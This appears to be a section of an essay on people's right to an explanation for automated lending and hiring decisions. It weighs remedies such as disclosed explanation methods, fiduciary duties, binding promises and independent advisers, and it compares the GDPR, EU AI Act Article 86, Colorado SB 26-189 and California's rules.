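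The accusation of a double standard doesn't apply to Vredenburgh, whose argument covers any powerful institution that people can't avoid, including one without computers. A more serious objection is that explanations rarely expose an error, but nobody can tell in advance when they will. If a lender refuses 100,000 people a year and 1% of the refusals result from wrong data, explanations would expose an error for only 1,000 people, and neither they nor the lender know who they are. Everyone charged with a crime is allowed to hear the charge for a similar reason, even if most of them are guilty. This reply works best for explanations that cost little, and it would not justify an expensive personal plan for all 100,000 people.

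Karlan and Kugelberg could respond that many explanations would not help those 1,000 people either. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) want people to be able to contest decisions, but find counterfactual explanations an inefficient way to discover errors in data. Suppose a typing error has turned the applicant's three years in her job into three months. Her score falls to 50.5, and the lender truthfully tells her that it would have approved the loan if she had earned $9,500 more. That explanation would not lead her to the error, whereas a line stating "time in job: 3 months" would.

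Other critics doubt that software can supply the right kind of reason. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that the explanations people have moral grounds to want are difficult, if not impossible, to get from automated systems. Savulescu, Babic and Cohen distinguish the reason that moved someone to act from a reason that would justify the act. They argue that software which explains a model after the fact is presented as giving the first kind but gives at most the second. This is a bigger problem for discrimination law than for Vredenburgh, who mainly asks for justifying reasons. A lender that deducts points for age could justify refusing an applicant by citing low income, even if the applicant would have passed without the deduction.

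Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, base the duty to explain on trust and informed consent rather than self-advocacy. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, instead base it on a duty to give people proper consideration. They argue that using automated systems sometimes violates this duty, which counts against opaque systems.

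The case for a modest right to an explanation is stronger than the case against it, at least for credit and work. People should receive the data the company used, the main reasons for the decision and a usable description of the rule. These are cheap to provide and let people find mistakes that nobody else is looking for. The arguments for this right don't show that a lender should plan a borrower's life, so the law has less reason to require personal advice. The law can still restrict how a lender gives such advice.

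### Disclosing how the company chose the explanation

Barocas and colleagues think that companies should at least disclose how they generate explanations, and that the law on credit notices should require it. The applicant's letter could add: "We looked for the smallest single change that would get you a loan at 18%. We counted $10,000 of income as equal to two years in a job, and assumed nothing else about you would change."

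This would warn her that her years in the job might matter and prompt her to ask about other interest rates. It would reveal very little about the formula, because the lender compared dollars with years using the spread of its data, not the weights in its model. A US credit notice could state in a few words whether the lender had compared her with all applicants or only with those who narrowly passed.

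*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) similarly proposes that each explanation come with a card describing how robust and valid it is and what a reader may conclude from it. The company would have to state these limits, so readers would not need the expertise to recognise them. For example, a lender with a complex model might have to admit that two of the four reasons it gave would have been different if it had used another respectable explanation tool.

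Disclosure makes a company's choice of explanation method more visible but does not restrict it. After refusing a loan, a lender could still try several methods and disclose the one that suited it best. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) cites research showing that explanations are hard to audit in hindsight, so this may be difficult to catch. A better rule would require the lender to register its method with a regulator in advance and use it for everybody. The lender could still choose a method that favours it in general, but could not choose one to suit a particular dispute.

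The lender also learns nothing about the applicant's life by disclosing its method, so its advice may suit her no better than before. But the proposal only requires the lender to write a few sentences and give up very little secrecy, so it is hard to oppose.

### A duty to act in the person's interest

The legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed treating online companies as "information fiduciaries" when they hold sensitive data about people who depend on them. The companies would owe those people duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, similar to those of doctors and lawyers. Barocas and colleagues think the idea is worth exploring for explanations of automated decisions, because people may be unable to work out a sensible plan themselves, and the company advising them may prefer a particular plan for its own reasons.

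If the applicant mentioned that she expected a promotion with a $10,000 raise, a loyal lender would have to tell her that she could get the loan at 9% instead of 18% if she waited for the raise. If she said that an illness kept her from working longer hours, the lender could not use the illness against her in a later application. The duty would limit self-dealing and make it safer for her to ask for help.

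A duty to serve the applicant's interests would not remove the paternalism, because the lender must still decide what those interests are, and may ask her for more private facts to do so. The duty would also have to require the lender to keep her informed, as a lawyer's duty does. Otherwise the lender could leave out the two-year wait because it believed this was for her own good.

Lina Khan and David Pozen object in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that company directors already owe duties to the company and its shareholders, which would conflict with a duty to users whenever users' interests conflicted with profits. Balkin has replied that directors must obey the law even when this costs shareholders money, so a statute could give the duty to users priority. That resolves the legal conflict but not the financial one. The lender still loses the $900 in interest that the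 applicant saves, so it has an incentive to interpret its duty narrowly. A court would have to decide in each case whether a letter met the duty of loyalty.

A broad duty could also lead to less advice. US lenders do not have to advise people they refuse, and a lender that could be liable for disloyal advice might stop giving any. Narrower rules would secure much of the benefit and be easier to check. One rule could require a lender that gives advice to state the interest rate a person would get by following it and the best rate the lender offers. Another could bar the lender from considering, in later decisions about a person, anything she revealed while seeking advice.

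### Making the lender keep its word

Lenders regularly retrain their models, so advice can go out of date while someone is following it. Barocas and colleagues report that Wachter and colleagues propose that the law treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise, so that a person who made the recommended change would get the loan even if the model had since changed.

Suppose the applicant stays in her job and gets the $4,000 raise a year later. She now earns $54,000, has 4 years in the job and scores 62. But defaults have risen, and the lender now requires 63 points. It can refuse her again, although she did more than it asked, unless a binding promise requires it to lend.

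If she instead moves to a new job at $55,000, a lender that had promised a loan to anyone earning $54,000 would have to approve her with 55 points. To avoid this, the lender would add "as long as you stay in your present job" to its letter, which is the warning she needed. A binding promise gives the lender a financial reason to find and disclose the hidden conditions in its advice.

Lenders may try to escape their promise by adding "as long as nothing else changes", a condition nobody can guarantee over a year. The law should therefore require them to list the changes that would cancel the promise, and to bear the risk of any they leave out.

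A promise doesn't protect her from advice that makes her life worse. Suppose she turns down a job with good health insurance because leaving her current job would cancel the promise. She gets the raise and the loan, and then falls ill. The lender has kept its word, but she would have been better off without the letter. A binding promise may make this outcome more likely, because people have more reason to follow advice that carries a guarantee. The lender also remains free to promise a loan at 18% without mentioning the one at 9%.

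The guarantee can cost the lender money. If 20% of borrowers with her score default in a recession and repay nothing, a $10,000 loan at 18% returns $9,440 on average, a loss of $560 per promised loan. The lender might protect itself by telling people to earn $7,000 more when $4,000 would be enough. Letting the promise expire after, say, twelve months would limit the losses. The promise would also need exceptions for a new default or bankruptcy, and for cases in which the law forbids lending to someone who is unlikely to repay.

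Lenders can operate under commitments of this kind. In the United States, a lender that uses credit files to select people for unsolicited offers must generally honour an offer if the recipient still meets the selection criteria.

### Letting someone else choose

Another way to limit the lender's power is to stop it from choosing what to explain. Huang and Grote would let people ask the model a limited number of their own questions. The applicant could ask whether $55,000 and no years in the job would be enough, learn that they wouldn't, and turn down the new job. She would not have to tell the lender why she was asking.

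The limit on questions protects the lender's formula. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish between at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible rules, whereas ten well-chosen counterfactual explanations can reveal a linear rule with nine features exactly. Because yes-or-no answers reveal less, they are also less useful to the applicant. She also needs to know which features to ask about, and a list of features with her recorded values would tell her. The lender may still guess her plans from her questions, for example if she asks what would happen if her income fell by half, so it should not be allowed to keep the questions.

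People who don't know what to ask need an adviser. Vredenburgh's right to explanation includes free help from experts and advocates, partly because she doesn't think people should have to spend their lives mastering every institution that affects them. When Indiana automated its welfare decisions, she writes, people received notices of "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker to call to find out which document or signature was missing.

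An independent adviser would suit the applicant well. She could describe her health, the job offer and her deadline to someone who was not trying to sell her a loan. If the adviser could run the lender's model under a duty of confidentiality, the applicant would also learn that the new job would lower her score to 55. Her private information would go only to someone she had chosen to tell, and the lender's formula would stay secret from competitors. The adviser would still decide what to mention, but would be someone she had picked herself.

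Advisers who see many cases can also find patterns that one person would miss. If a hundred people with the same diagnosis failed the same personality test, an advocate who had heard from several of them would be far more likely to suspect discrimination than any one of them. Lenders may worry that an adviser who had read a hundred of their letters could reconstruct their formula. That is a reason to require advisers to keep the letters confidential, but not to stop people from consulting them.

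If one in ten refused applicants used half an hour of an adviser's time at $60 an hour, the service would cost $3 per refusal. A levy on all lenders would be a better way to fund it than payments from individual lenders, because an adviser who depended on one lender's payments would have a reason not to upset that lender. Vredenburgh suggests that AI systems could give the advice when the stakes are lower. They would be cheaper, but it would matter just as much who controlled them.

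### Simpler models and official checks

Most of these rules are unnecessary if the lender uses a model it can explain in full, like SCHUFA's table of points. Savulescu and colleagues approve of simple models where developers can build them, but note that this is hard when the data are complex, such as text and images. It is easier in lending, where most of the data are numbers and categories, though a lender that analysed bank transactions in detail might have the same problem.

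The law could require lenders to use data from their own loans to show how much they gain from complex models, instead of banning those models. Suppose a lender makes 10,000 loans of $10,000 each, and a complex model reduces the number of defaults from 500 to 480. If defaulters repay nothing, the model saves the lender $200,000, or $20 a loan. Borrowers might reasonably accept slightly more expensive loans in exchange for a rule they can read. If the complex model prevented 200 defaults instead of 20, a ban would be much harder to defend.

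Even when the model is simple, the applicant has to accept the lender's choice of what to count. Challenging that choice requires examining the system as a whole, which officials can do better than she can. They can see secret formulas and other people's records without disclosing them, and can compare thousands of decisions. Huang and Grote also think that ordinary people can't be expected to judge a model's reliability, so experts should judge it and the public should be assured that they have.

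This is a good reason to add official review to individual explanations, but a poor one to replace them. An audit would show that the lender's model predicted repayment well and treated men and women alike, but probably not that one applicant's three years had become three months. New York City's law on automated hiring tools has this weakness. It requires bias audits and notice to applicants, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). A rejected applicant can learn that software was involved and that someone tested it for bias, and still not find out why it rejected her.

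Officials also need time and staff. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a new law on automated decisions in lending, hiring, housing and several other fields, makes the state's attorney general solely responsible for enforcement. It provides $46,190 for the first year and assumes that enforcement will require two-fifths of one additional full-time job.

### What four laws require

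The United States has no general right to an explanation, so people refused something other than credit rely mainly on state laws. The table compares Colorado's law and California's rules with the two main EU provisions.

| Law | What the company must tell a refused person | What it may withhold | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | The procedure and principles it applied to her data, in terms she can understand | Trade secrets and other people's data, if an authority or court agrees | Data protection authorities and courts |
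| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | Whatever other EU or national law exempts | Market surveillance authorities |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | What it decided and what role the software played, within 30 days; on request, the software's name and developer and the kinds and sources of data | Trade secrets, if it tells her that it is withholding something; details that would compromise legally required fraud controls | The attorney general |
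| California's rules on automated decision-making technology | On request, the purpose of the software, its logic and how the company used the result | Trade secrets and details that would help fraudsters | The state's privacy agency and attorney general |

Article 86 of the AI Act goes further than the GDPR in one respect, because it covers decisions that people make based on a high-risk system's output. A company therefore can't avoid it by giving a person the final say. It would have helped the Uber driver who lost his claim to information about the software because Uber had interviewed him. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Its wording is also vaguer than the GDPR's as interpreted by the CJEU, and the phrase "main elements" lets the company decide which elements are main.

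It is uncertain when the Article 86 right to an explanation starts to apply. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 for most of its rules. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems used in areas such as employment and credit assessment to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* says the delay covers most of the high-risk duties in Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which suggests that the right has applied since August 2026. But the rule that defines high-risk systems is in Chapter III, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the new date as applying to the systems themselves. A lender could therefore argue that it owes nobody an Article 86 explanation until December 2027. An applicant would be safer relying on the GDPR if no person made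 the decision.

Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed SB 26-189 on 14 May 2026. The law covers software that materially influences a decision, even if a person makes the final choice. It replaces a 2024 act that would have required companies to state the principal reasons for an adverse decision. The new law requires only a plain description of the decision and of the software's part in it, so a rejected job applicant could receive everything the text lists without learning why the employer rejected her. The attorney general must adopt more detailed rules by 1 January 2027, and those rules may require more.

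She can also ask the company to correct wrong data and to have a person reconsider the decision, though the company only has to offer this review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must know the principal factors behind the software's output, but nothing in the text requires anyone to tell her what they are. The law also requires the reviewer not to simply defer to the software, which is sensible but hard to ensure. Buijsman describes an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters assessed job candidates using software. Those whose software was 85% accurate did worse than those whose software was 75% accurate, because they put in less effort.

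The applicant would gain little from the Colorado law. A lender that sends the federal credit notice doesn't need to send another if that notice also contains what the state requires. She might get "length of employment" and a sentence about software. If the lender withheld a trade secret, it would have to tell her so. That would help her, because she relied on the $4,000 figure without knowing that anything was missing. But the lender would have to tell her only about withheld information that the law otherwise required it to disclose, which doesn't include other routes to approval.

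People can't sue under the new law itself, and until 2030 the attorney general usually has to give a company 60 days to correct a violation before taking action. The law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay the law.

California's privacy agency completed its rules in September 2025, and companies that already use such software for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must explain the logic well enough for a person to understand how the software used her information to produce a result about her. This requirement is closer to the European standard than Colorado's list is. But the rules cover only software that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. California's privacy law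 also exempts data that lenders handle under federal financial privacy law, so the applicant's lender mostly would not have to explain its decision, though an employer that used software to reject her probably would.

None of the four laws expressly requires a company to disclose how it chose what to put in an explanation, keep the promises its advice implies or put the recipient's interests first. The laws do much more to stop a company from staying silent than to limit its choice of what to say. The GDPR comes closest to limiting that choice, because an authority that orders a company to explain the principles it applied can reject an account that leaves out something important.

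The Digital Omnibus could weaken that protection, although the GDPR's present articles apply until it becomes law. One of the European Commission's proposals would let companies refuse data access requests as abusive if people make them for purposes other than data protection. In November, netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* page reported a European Trade Union Institute study that found the Commission's package would weaken workers' data protection rights. Uber drivers had used access requests to defend their rights at work. A lender might argue that the applicant is really interested in getting a loan, not in data protection. That argument should fail when she asks about an automated refusal, because the CJEU has held that the explanation exists mainly to help people contest the decision. But she might have to go to court to establish that.
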